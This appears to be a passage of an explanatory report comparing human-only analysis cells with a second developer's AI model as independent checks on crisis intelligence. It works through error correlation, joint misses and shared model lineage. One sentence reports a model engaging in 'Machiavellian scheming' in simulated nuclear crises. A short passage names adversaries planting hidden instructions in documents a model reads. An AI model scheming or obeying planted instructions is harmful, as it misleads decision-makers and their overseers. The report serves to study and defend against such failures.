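# Human-Only Analysis and Multiple AI Model Families as Independent Checks in Crisis Decisions

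## The two designs and what each is meant to catch

An independent check on an assessment is a second assessment of the same question by people or systems that had no part in the first. Intelligence services have used such checks for decades, mostly against ordinary human error. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, create a new need for them, because if every analyst in a service consults the same model, one fault in that model can affect every assessment the service writes. A government that wants a second opinion free of that fault has two main options. It can withhold AI from some of its analysts, or it can put the question to a model from a different developer. These methods guard against different failures, though officials may treat them as equivalent because both give a minister a second document to compare with the first.

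An invented case illustrates the difference. A country announces its annual autumn exercise and then moves five brigades to within sixty kilometres of a neighbour's border. The neighbour's cabinet has thirty-six hours to decide whether to call up reserves, and it asks its intelligence service whether the mobilisation is an exercise or preparation for an attack. Either mistake is dangerous, since an unnecessary call-up may itself look like preparation for war. The service holds about four hundred raw reports: satellite images of the camps, intercepted radio traffic, videos of trains from social media, diplomats' cables, and a human source's claim that field hospitals near the border have received fresh blood. Blood spoils quickly and an army on exercise needs little of it, so a delivery would be significant evidence of a planned attack, but the source made the claim up for money.

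### One question, three set-ups

In the simplest set-up, analysts put the reports into one language model, ask it for a summary and a list of explanations, and write the assessment with its help. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is moving in this direction. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes deputy director Michael Ellis as expecting AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, the assistants will help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people keep making the important decisions. Neither article specifies whether the assistants will run on one developer's models or several.

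People work throughout this set-up, but they don't check the model independently, because the analyst sees its view before forming one. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop where technology and regional experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI adviser. The discussion suggested that the adviser could break up groupthink by raising options nobody had considered, or could draw the whole room towards its own view. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The workshop gathered opinions about an imaginary system and did not measure any effects, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative.

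For this reason the analysts and their model make up a single channel. A channel is a team or system that produces its own assessment of a question, from evidence to judgment, before seeing anyone else's. Asking the same model to argue the opposite case does not create another channel. US analysts already have a duty to test their conclusions against competing hypotheses, and an opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now do this at scale. That would probably improve the channel, but if the model has misidentified one of the five brigades, the error will appear in both the case for an exercise and the case for an attack.

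Suppose the service now adds a cell of six analysts who receive the same four hundred reports in their original form and write down their judgment before they learn what the model-assisted team thinks. This cell is a human-only channel if its analysts do not use language models to find, summarise, reason about or write up the evidence. Because the rule covers every step, it is called full withholding. It also makes the work slow. At five minutes a report, one person needs more than thirty-three hours to read everything, which is nearly all the time the cabinet has. Six people can divide the reports, but then nobody has read them all.

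Partial withholding is less demanding. It forbids AI drafting but lets analysts keep AI search and summaries. Because humans write every sentence of the assessment, a reader could easily mistake it for independent work. *AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, divides intelligence into sensing (collecting information) and sense-making (processing it for decision-makers). Summarizing is part of sense-making. If the model's summary omits a report that the brigades left their ammunition at home, the analyst who drafts by hand never learns of it. The CIA's OSIRIS platform could already produce this situation. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, it uses language models to condense large volumes of open-source material into summaries for analysts.

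Some cases are borderline even under full withholding. The CIA's AI projects include language translation, so an intercept may pass through a model before any analyst reads it. A strict cell would need human linguists or at least access to the original recording. Intelligence services do not appear to have published rules for such a cell, and a government that wanted one would have to settle these points itself. It would also need to know which reports a model had already processed. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes that analytic standards should cover AI data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and such records would help identify those reports.

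The other design lets the analysts keep their tools and adds a model from a second developer. Staff who have not seen the first assessment give this model the same raw reports and put the question in their own words. If an analyst in a hurry instead pastes the first model's draft into the second model and asks whether the reasoning holds, the answer may be useful as a review. But the service still has only one channel, because the second model has received the first one's selection of evidence and its framing of the question.

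Side by side, the arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw reports | Tools | When the assessments meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with analysts using it | The model; the analysts see some reports and many summaries | Any | Never, since there is only one |
| Partial withholding | The model; the cell sees some reports and many summaries | AI search and summaries, no AI drafting | After both teams have filed |
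| Full withholding (human-only channel) | The cell's analysts, in the original | Databases, maps, ordinary search; no language model at any step | After both teams have filed |
| Second developer's model | The second model and the staff who run it | The second developer's models only | After both teams have filed |

An adjudicator, which may be a person, group or model, then compares the results and decides what reaches the decision-maker. When one channel reports an exercise and the other an attack, the adjudicator learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The comparison also takes time. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the AI's recommendations and to weigh those recommendations against the human experts in the room. A second channel adds to this work, which has to fit within the cabinet's thirty-six hours.

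### Competing assessments before AI

The best-known American experiment in competitive analysis took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that official estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. It obtained permission for three groups of outside experts, together known as Team B, to examine the same data as the government's own analysts, Team A. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that the two sides drafted independently, with only occasional contact, and then met formally three times to debate their findings. The exchange was productive on technical questions but not on Soviet objectives, where the committee concluded that the make-up of the Team B group had left the outcome "predetermined".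 It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Separate drafting did not correct for the bias of a panel whose members all leaned the same way. A rule against AI would not correct for it either, because six analysts who already expect an invasion will probably read the reports about the brigades as evidence of one.

Missile warning requires a greater difference between checks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, traces the practice through a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction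 calls the practice "dual phenomenology", which pairs infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch with radar. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* instead describes pairing infrared with sensors for nuclear detonations, but both pairings are meant to combine sources that rely on different physical principles. For example, solar glare can confuse an infrared detector but will not produce a radar track of a missile.

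Hayes also shows that commanders relax the standard for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops in a theatre of war. Flight times are so brief that commanders prefer the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. A cabinet with thirty-six hours has more time, but it still faces a milder version of the same choice each time it waits for a second assessment.

Whether two language models can differ from each other as infrared differs from radar depends on how developers make them.

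### How developers build a language model

The work has two stages, the first of which is base training. The developer collects an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, news and computer code. A program goes through this text and predicts, at each point, which word or fragment of a word comes next. It compares its prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation more likely. After trillions of predictions, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly. Nobody enters rules about mobilisations into it. Its output about brigades near a border reflects how people have written about earlier build-ups, and people have probably written far more about those that ended in invasion than about exercises that did not.

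A base model continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so the developer trains it further to give preferred answers. People write sample replies for it to imitate. Others mark the better of two replies, and the developer turns those marks into a reward that strengthens whatever tendencies earned it. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer and supply the reward instead. This training affects the model's ability and also its manner, including how readily it commits to a probability, how alarming its wording is, and which requests it refuses.

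Developers make different choices at both stages, and their models behave differently as a result. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran models from three developers through a tournament of simulated nuclear crises and reported that Claude managed escalation carefully, GPT was biased towards optimism and Gemini engaged in Machiavellian scheming. This variety is a reason to consult a second developer's model. It is weaker evidence that the models would make different factual mistakes, because models with different styles of play could still misread a satellite image in the same way.

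A model's weights normally don't change when a crisis arrives. The four hundred reports reach the model in its prompt, the text an operator supplies along with the question. The assessment therefore depends on tendencies that training fixed months earlier and on documents supplied that morning. However differently two developers trained their models, both models will receive the false claim about the blood.

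Models contracted from different developers may also have been trained more similarly than the developers' names suggest. A model family is the set of models one developer builds from its own base models. A model's lineage is broader and includes everything the model descends from: its base model, its training data, and any other model whose outputs were used to train it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers use it within a family to give a small, cheap model some of a large one's abilities. They can also use it across families, and the new model may then pick up the older one's habits and errors.

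Suppose the service's main model comes from developer A and its second from developer B, and that B trained partly on answers from A's model. The two families then have overlapping lineages and quite possibly make some of the same mistakes. A defence contractor might offer a third product under its own brand that also runs on A's model. A product's lineage is harder to establish than its brand, since developers seldom publish their training data in full.

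### Mistakes, compromise and loss of supply

How much this matters depends on why the service wants a second channel. Officials tend to treat three different aims as one, and a design that serves one aim can fail another.

The most familiar aim is to catch mistakes, such as a misidentified brigade or a tendency to treat every build-up as a bluff. This requires channels with low error correlation, meaning they seldom err on the same questions in the same direction. Both designs can help, but every channel reads the false blood report, so it can mislead all of them at once. Removing AI from six desks does not prevent this kind of shared-cause failure. An analyst in the human-only cell might still catch the error by telephoning the officer who runs the source and asking how the source saw inside a field hospital, but an analyst with an AI assistant could make the same call.

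A check that catches accidental errors may not survive compromise, which is deliberate interference by an adversary or insider that changes what a channel concludes. For example, the mobilising country might plant hidden instructions in a document that the model will process, or pay a technician who maintains the system. Unlike accidental errors, an adversary looks for whatever the channels have in common. Two models from different developers may have quite different weaknesses but still run on the same servers, take their documents from the same feed and have the same administrator. Their errors could be nearly unrelated in normal use, yet one intruder could quickly corrupt both. An attack on the models would not reach the human-only cell, though the cell remains exposed to forged reports and to a disloyal member.

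The last aim is to keep a service available when a supplier is lost. A developer can go out of business, suffer an outage or get into a dispute with its customer. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon classified Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a supply chain risk after the company tried to use its contract to restrict the use of its models for lethal strikes and mass surveillance. A backup model from a second developer only has to work, and it is most useful if it closely resembles the one it replaces, because analysts can keep the same prompts and habits. A distilled near-copy from another company would therefore serve this aim very well, although it would be a very poor check on mistakes.

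The human-only cell, by contrast, needs no supplier and may well notice errors peculiar to the models, but six people cannot take over a whole service's reading on the day its AI contract ends. A service that bought a second model family to meet a continuity requirement, in turn, cannot assume that it now has an independent assessment of the brigades on the border. It would first have to find out how often its two models are wrong together.

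## How independence is measured, and when a second channel helps

To measure whether two channels tend to be wrong together, a service needs past questions whose answers it now knows. Each channel gives a probability for each question without seeing the other's. A channel's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A channel that put the chance of an attack at 70% has an error of +0.7 if no attack came and −0.3 if one did. The error correlation, r, is the correlation between the two channels' errors across all the questions. It is 1 when the errors rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

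Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured errors this way for models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions and found an average r of 0.77. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for pairs of human forecasters in a crowd. Neither figure comes from crisis assessments, but 0.77 and 0.2 are reasonable high and low values to calculate with.

### The effective number of channels

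Suppose a service averages the estimates of n equally good channels. The typical size of a channel's errors is their spread, or standard deviation, and the square of the spread is the variance. If the errors are independent, some are too high while others are too low, so they partly cancel, and the average has only 1/n of the variance of a single channel. Correlated errors cancel less. When every pair of channels has correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single channel. The effective number of channels is the number of independent channels that would bring the variance down equally far:

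effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Three channels with r = 0.77 count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent channels. With r = 0.2, they count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Spiro puts the three models at about 1.3, but that is the limit for any number of models with r = 0.77.

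As n grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/r. It always stays below that limit when r is less than 1, because n·r is then smaller than 1 + (n − 1)r. At r = 0.77, a thousand models would be equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, so a government could license a model from every developer in the world and still have the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions. At r = 0.2 the limit is 5, and ten channels are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such bounds for dependent sources in general and found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

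An adjudicator should therefore give less weight to agreement among models whose errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models chose the better of two answers on 1,133 test items. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.206, but the ten were worth just 3.5 independent judges, and a statistical test that treated their votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of 2.85. Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges who agreed would have been right about 99.99% of the time. A minister who hears that nine systems all expect an exercise may feel far more certain than that record would justify.

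The formula assumes that every pair of channels is equally correlated, which is seldom exactly true. Kohli repeated the calculation for the nine models without this assumption, and the result changed only from 2.18 to 2.16. The assumption could be much less accurate for a mix of human and AI channels, since two models may resemble each other far more than either resembles a group of analysts.

### How often both channels miss

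A cabinet may care less about the average size of errors than about a particular failure, in which an attack is coming and neither channel warns of it. Let p be the chance that a channel misses a real attack, and suppose it is the same for both. If the misses are independent, both channels miss with probability p². If they always coincide, the probability is p. The correlation between misses measures how far the true figure lies along the way from p² to p, a distance of p(1 − p). So:

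chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

When two channels each miss 10% of a thousand real attacks, each misses a hundred. If the channels are independent, ten attacks (1%) get past both. At r = 0.2, twenty-eight (2.8%) get past both. At r = 0.77, seventy-nine (7.9%) do, so the second channel catches only twenty-one of the hundred attacks that the first missed.

When a question has only two possible answers, two channels that are both wrong must agree. If both wrongly report an exercise, the adjudicator sees no disagreement and has no reason to look further. The chance of a joint miss therefore matters a great deal to a service that uses a second channel as an alarm.

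Independence also increases false alarms if the service warns the cabinet whenever either channel does. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm over 10% of harmless mobilisations. At least one channel will then do so in 19% of these cases if the two are independent, compared with about 17% if their false alarms correlate at r = 0.2 and about 12% at r = 0.77. A cabinet that could provoke a war by calling up its reserves may not want to act on a warning from only one channel, but if it waits until both agree, it loses the second channel's protection against misses.

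The r in this formula is the correlation between misses, which are yes-or-no events. Spiro's 0.77 is a correlation between probability errors, so the 7.9% is an illustration, not a forecast. A third measure in common use is the correlation between hidden scores. It assumes that each channel has an unseen score on each question and misses when that score falls below some threshold. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between misses and 0.78 between hidden scores for the same 67 models on the same mathematics problems. If 0.77 were a correlation between hidden scores, two channels that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss about 5% of them, not 7.9%. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis confused the two measures and so overstated an effect more than tenfold. An official who compares correlations from two suppliers should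 therefore ask which kind each supplier calculated.

### When a less accurate channel still helps

The human-only cell from the border case will probably be less accurate than the model-assisted team on some kinds of questions, if only because it has six people and thirty-six hours. Whether it should still influence the final estimate depends on the benchmark the combined estimate has to outperform.

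*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) sets out an old identity for any average of forecasts. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus a term for how far the members differ. Suppose the model puts the chance of an attack at 80%, the cell puts it at 40%, and the attack comes. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The combined forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, which is below that average, as it always is when members differ, but well above the model's 0.04. A service with a good channel therefore needs to know when adding a weaker one will reduce its error over many questions.

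Let s₁ be the error spread of the better channel and s₂ that of the worse one. Start with the better channel alone, whose variance is s₁², and shift a small share of the weight, w, to the worse one. The better channel now contributes less, which lowers the variance by about 2w·s₁². The two channels' shared errors raise it by about 2w·r·s₁·s₂. (The remaining terms contain w², which is negligible when w is small.) The shift helps if the reduction is larger than the increase, which simplifies to

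r < s₁/s₂

A cell whose errors are 30% larger than the model's therefore improves the estimate whenever their correlation is below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. (The match with Spiro's figure is a coincidence.) If its errors are twice as large, the correlation has to be below 0.5. Above the threshold, the formula for the best average gives the worse channel a negative weight, so the adjudicator should move away from that channel's opinion. This is correct if r is known exactly, but few adjudicators would want to defend it to a cabinet, and leaving the channel out of the average would be safer.

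With the best possible weights, the variance of the combined estimate is

s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

This allows a direct comparison between the two designs, with the error spread of the service's main model set to 1. The service can add either an equally good model from a second developer, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the main model, or a human-only cell with 30% larger errors. The cell's correlation with the main model is unknown, so the table shows results for two values.

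| Combination | Error correlation | Best weight on the second channel | Variance | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | – | – | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Main model and second model | 0.77 | 50% | 0.885 | 0.94 |
| Main model and human-only cell | 0.3 | 32% | 0.805 | 0.90 |
| Main model and human-only cell | 0.6 | 19% | 0.957 | 0.98 |

The cell is the better addition if its correlation with the model is 0.3 and the worse one if it is 0.6. The two designs are equally good at about 0.45. At a correlation of 0.3, the cell could have errors up to about 55% larger than the model's and still be the better choice. The 30% and both of the cell's correlations are invented, so the example cannot show which design a government should buy. That depends on the correlation, which the government would have to measure for its own analysts and models.

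The weights also matter. An adjudicator who gives the model's and the cell's estimates equal weight gets a variance of 1.06 when r is 0.6, which is worse than ignoring the cell. Chen found the same problem in practice across all 455 groups of three that can be formed from fifteen models. On a hard set of questions, an unweighted majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best member of the group, because weaker models outvoted the strong one.

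Aitchison and colleagues found evidence for the other side of the rule when they tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination used four of the models. The hardest to replace was Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate alone. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on the tournament's scale, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals. They also concern similarity between forecasts, which is not quite the same as similarity between errors.

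### Measuring the correlation

A usable estimate of r takes more questions than a service may expect. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.45 on fifty questions is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.65. That range includes both of the cell's correlations in the table, so fifty questions are too few to tell which design is better. Three hundred questions would narrow the range to roughly 0.36 to 0.54.

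The questions must also be new to the models. A model trained on reports of an event can recall the outcome, in which case the test no longer measures forecasting. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested fifteen models on 254 questions from a prediction market. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than small ones that run on an ordinary computer, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training had ended. Since the inclusion rule depends on s₁/s₂, a gap that is four times too large could lead a service to reject a channel that would have helped. To address this problem, Spiro excluded questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation was almost unchanged at 0.78. This suggests that recall had little effect on that result, though the check could not remove questions whose answers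 were in the training data of only one or two models.

Well-known past crises are a poor test of the human cell because its analysts will remember how those crises ended. A fair test would give both channels current questions and wait for the outcomes.

### What an average correlation hides

Correlation is unaffected by an error that is the same every time. If two channels both overstate the chance of an attack by ten points on every question, and their remaining errors are unrelated, r is 0, but averaging the channels still leaves the ten-point error. This is a realistic worry because all three of Spiro's models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. A service should report each channel's average error next to r, and correct for it before using any of the formulas above.

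A low r can also hide a small group of questions on which every channel fails. For example, two channels might each miss 8% of attacks on ordinary questions, independently of each other, but both always miss the 2.2% of attacks in which the attacker has deceived everyone, perhaps with a false report. Overall, each channel misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.2, the same low value as before. A hundred more channels of this kind would catch none of the deceptive cases. If the service tested its channels only on routine questions, it would measure a correlation of zero.

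With more than two channels, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three channels each miss 10% of attacks and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, all three could miss the same attack in anywhere from 0 to 2.8% of cases. Chen makes this point formally and shows that it matters for real models. All 67 models gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen also gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. Almost none of the questions were missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but ten were when the options were removed. Intelligence questions usually come without a list of answers, so a correlation taken from a multiple-choice exam is likely to be too optimistic.

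One response is to model all the channels' errors jointly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) does this with a Gaussian copula, which gives each model a hidden score of the kind described earlier, draws all the scores from one bell-shaped joint distribution, and sets each model's threshold to match its error rate. When fitted to twelve models answering medical questions, the copula reproduced quite closely how often a given number of models failed at once.

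A theorem in the same work shows that the error rate of equally good, equally correlated models does not fall to zero as their number grows without limit, even if their answers are combined perfectly. For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the remaining error is about 7.2% when their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.77, and about 0.2% when the correlation is 0.2. This error comes from the difficulty the models share, which more models of the same kind cannot remove.

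Chen disputes that the copula captures the worst cases. When fitted to the 67 models, it predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true rate. The two findings may be compatible, because Chen's discrepancy was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models, and the other finding came from a pool of only twelve. For a government with two or three channels, the copula is probably adequate if it is fitted on questions that include some hard ones.

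Another response is to choose channels by a diversity score, such as how often they disagree. These scores are easy to calculate but can be misleading. Two independent channels that are each wrong 10% of the time disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions. Two channels that are each wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, disagree on 21%. The second pair looks more diverse, although it is less accurate and less independent.

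*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) formed all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four from thirty models and compared five diversity scores with the benefit each group got from voting. Among three-model groups, the accuracy of the members accounted for 92% of the variation in disagreement, and for 99% of the variation in a score that counts every question that at least one of a pair gets wrong. After Kim controlled for accuracy, only the rate at which pairs of models missed the same question was consistently related to the benefit of voting, and groups with more shared misses benefited less. This relationship was much weaker on hard questions. The audit used multiple-choice exams, and its main results come from questions for which all thirty models gave a readable answer, which tended to be the easier ones.

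Error correlation has this problem too. If two channels answered 50% to every question, their errors would correlate perfectly (r = 1), even though they shared only ignorance and no mistaken belief. Part of Spiro's 0.77 may likewise reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Averaging can't cancel an error that both channels make, whatever its cause, but unforeseeable events make it harder to conclude from the correlation that the models reason alike. A comparison between models and people is therefore fair only if both answered the same questions and their errors are measured in the same way.

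The most direct check of independence is to count the attacks that both channels missed, but a service will rarely have enough such cases. With forty past attacks and channels that each miss 10%, a service should expect about one joint miss at r = 0.2 and about three at r = 0.77. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

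## Why models from different developers make the same mistakes

A service that can't count joint misses itself has to rely on researchers' measurements from public test questions. The largest set comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the stored answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, the researchers found the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

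This measure records only whether two models choose the same option when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and those options would attract human candidates too. The 60% figure is good evidence that models' errors are alike, but it can't show that they are more alike than people's.

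Two channels would make some of the same mistakes even if their makers had nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others for everybody. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out this explanation, which Eckhardt and Lee first gave for independently written computer programs. Suppose that nine attacks in ten are easy to recognise and each channel misses 2% of them, while one in ten is well disguised and each channel misses 82%. Each channel then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if neither channel influences the other, both miss the same attack in 6.8% of cases, and the correlation between their misses is 0.64. Using a model from a different developer cannot reduce this part of the correlation, only the part that comes from what developers share.

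### What developers share

Ghanem lists the things two models can share, including training data, lineage, later training and the tools around them. Ghanem argues that changing the vendor addresses the later training and part of the lineage but typically leaves the training data overlapping. The list is an argument, not a measurement, and the evidence for its items varies a great deal.

Researchers often name overlapping training text as a cause, but this is hard to test. Spiro suggests that because developers all train on large portions of the public internet, their models learn the same narratives and the same sense of how often things happen. Consistent with this, the errors of Spiro's three models varied by topic in much the same way as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found evidence that training shapes errors. He asked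 GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the passage that contained the answer. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the question as well and left only the options, the model still had strong preferences, though not always for the same option. These preferences cannot come from weighing the question, so they presumably come from training. Neither finding shows that shared text makes different developers' models agree. Showing that would require training models on deliberately different text while holding everything else constant, and Spiro leaves separating the causes to future work.

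The evidence is firmer for models that share a base architecture or a developer. Many Hugging Face models are open, so Kim and colleagues could see which base architecture each one used. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, they found that pairs with the same architecture matched on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company 6.6 points more often. On Helm, the same-company difference was only 2.2 points. Individual pairs can be much closer, such as two of Meta's Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time on Helm. One of the two handles images and builds on a related text-only model.

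Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the models. One company may have built on the other's model or trained on its answers, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model under two names. We can't tell which from the answers alone. A government that had bought both models would have paid two companies for what was, on these questions, a single source of answers.

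Some developers disclose which model theirs is based on. NVIDIA, for example, sells a model called Llama 3.3 Nemotron, whose name refers to Meta's Llama. But a developer that had distilled a rival's model without permission would have good reason to keep quiet, so nobody can say how much of the similarity between brands comes from distillation. Ghanem's proposed test for shared lineage does not require disclosure. The customer gives both models a set of questions with known answers and counts how often they give the same wrong answer. The Google and Writer models would have failed this test.

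Similar later training may also lead models to make the same mistakes, but there is little beyond conjecture to support this. Spiro suggests that training on human ratings draws models towards the same standard for a helpful answer, including how confident it should sound. All three of Spiro's models lean towards "yes", which fits this explanation. Shared training text would explain the lean equally well if people write more about events that happen than about events that don't.

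Developers also measure their models against many of the same public tests, and tuning models to do well on them may give them the same habits. Ghanem includes shared tests among the common causes but does not estimate their effect. Faulty tests can also make models look more alike than they are. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right, so the models' answer was probably a good one.

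Wrong reference answers seem too rare to explain the general pattern of shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough estimates of quantities, and an audit of the reference answers flagged 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. An intelligence service's archive may contain more mistakes than a published test. If the official record of an old crisis is wrong, two channels that read the crisis correctly will both appear to have misread it.

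### Whether better models err more alike

Better models make fewer mistakes, and therefore fewer in common, but in Kim and colleagues' data the mistakes they still make are more alike than those of weaker models. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did, about six times the effect of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face the increase was 5 points, slightly less than the company effect.

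Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a score that corrects for accuracy. Among popular leading models, the score rose with capability. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If the actual figure is 90%, they have 8 points of agreement beyond chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.44. Goel and colleagues refined this older calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option, so that a 49–51 split and a 51–49 split no longer count as opposite answers.

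Recent work suggests that using frontier models, the most capable available, from different developers may not make their errors any more independent than using models from one developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged which of two answers was better, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent ones. Pairs of a frontier model and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, had a correlation of 0.07. The experiment could not identify the reason.

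Two studies suggest, contrary to others, that stronger models' mistakes overlap less than weaker models' do. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' replies deviated from what 62 tasks required. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This result covers only one pair of strong models and measures deviation instead of right and wrong answers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that strong models' failures on programming tests overlapped less with other models' failures than weak models' failures did.

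The format of the questions may explain part of the conflict. When a strong model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, the question probably has an unusually tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and either would lead other strong models to the same answer. A programming task offers no ready-made wrong answers. Assessing the brigades on the border is more like a programming task in this respect, though the service's question ("exercise or attack?") turns it into a choice between two options.

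### Models that judge models

Similar errors also matter when a model compares the channels. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the models it judged averaged 0.84. After the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. But on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

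Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that shares an error with the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct. It will also mark down correct answers wherever it is wrong itself, so it underrates models better than itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the related theoretical result that, of two outside sources with the same error rate, a model will adopt more errors from the one whose mistakes resemble its own, because it already leans toward them. An adjudicator built on the service's main model would thus tend to side with the main model in just those disagreements where the second channel had caught an error.

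### What Spiro's 0.77 measures

Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 comes from forecasting, the kind of task closest to the cabinet's question. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that had been settled between 2019 and 2025. The models were given only the questions' titles and background descriptions. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs.

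Because Spiro's errors are forecasts minus outcomes, any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. The effect is not confined to the extreme case of two channels that always answer 50%. Take a set of questions on which the event has a true chance of 30%. Two forecasters know this roughly, and each adds private misjudgements with a spread of 20 percentage points that have nothing to do with the other's. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both sets of errors, and the private misjudgements add 0.04 to each. The correlation is

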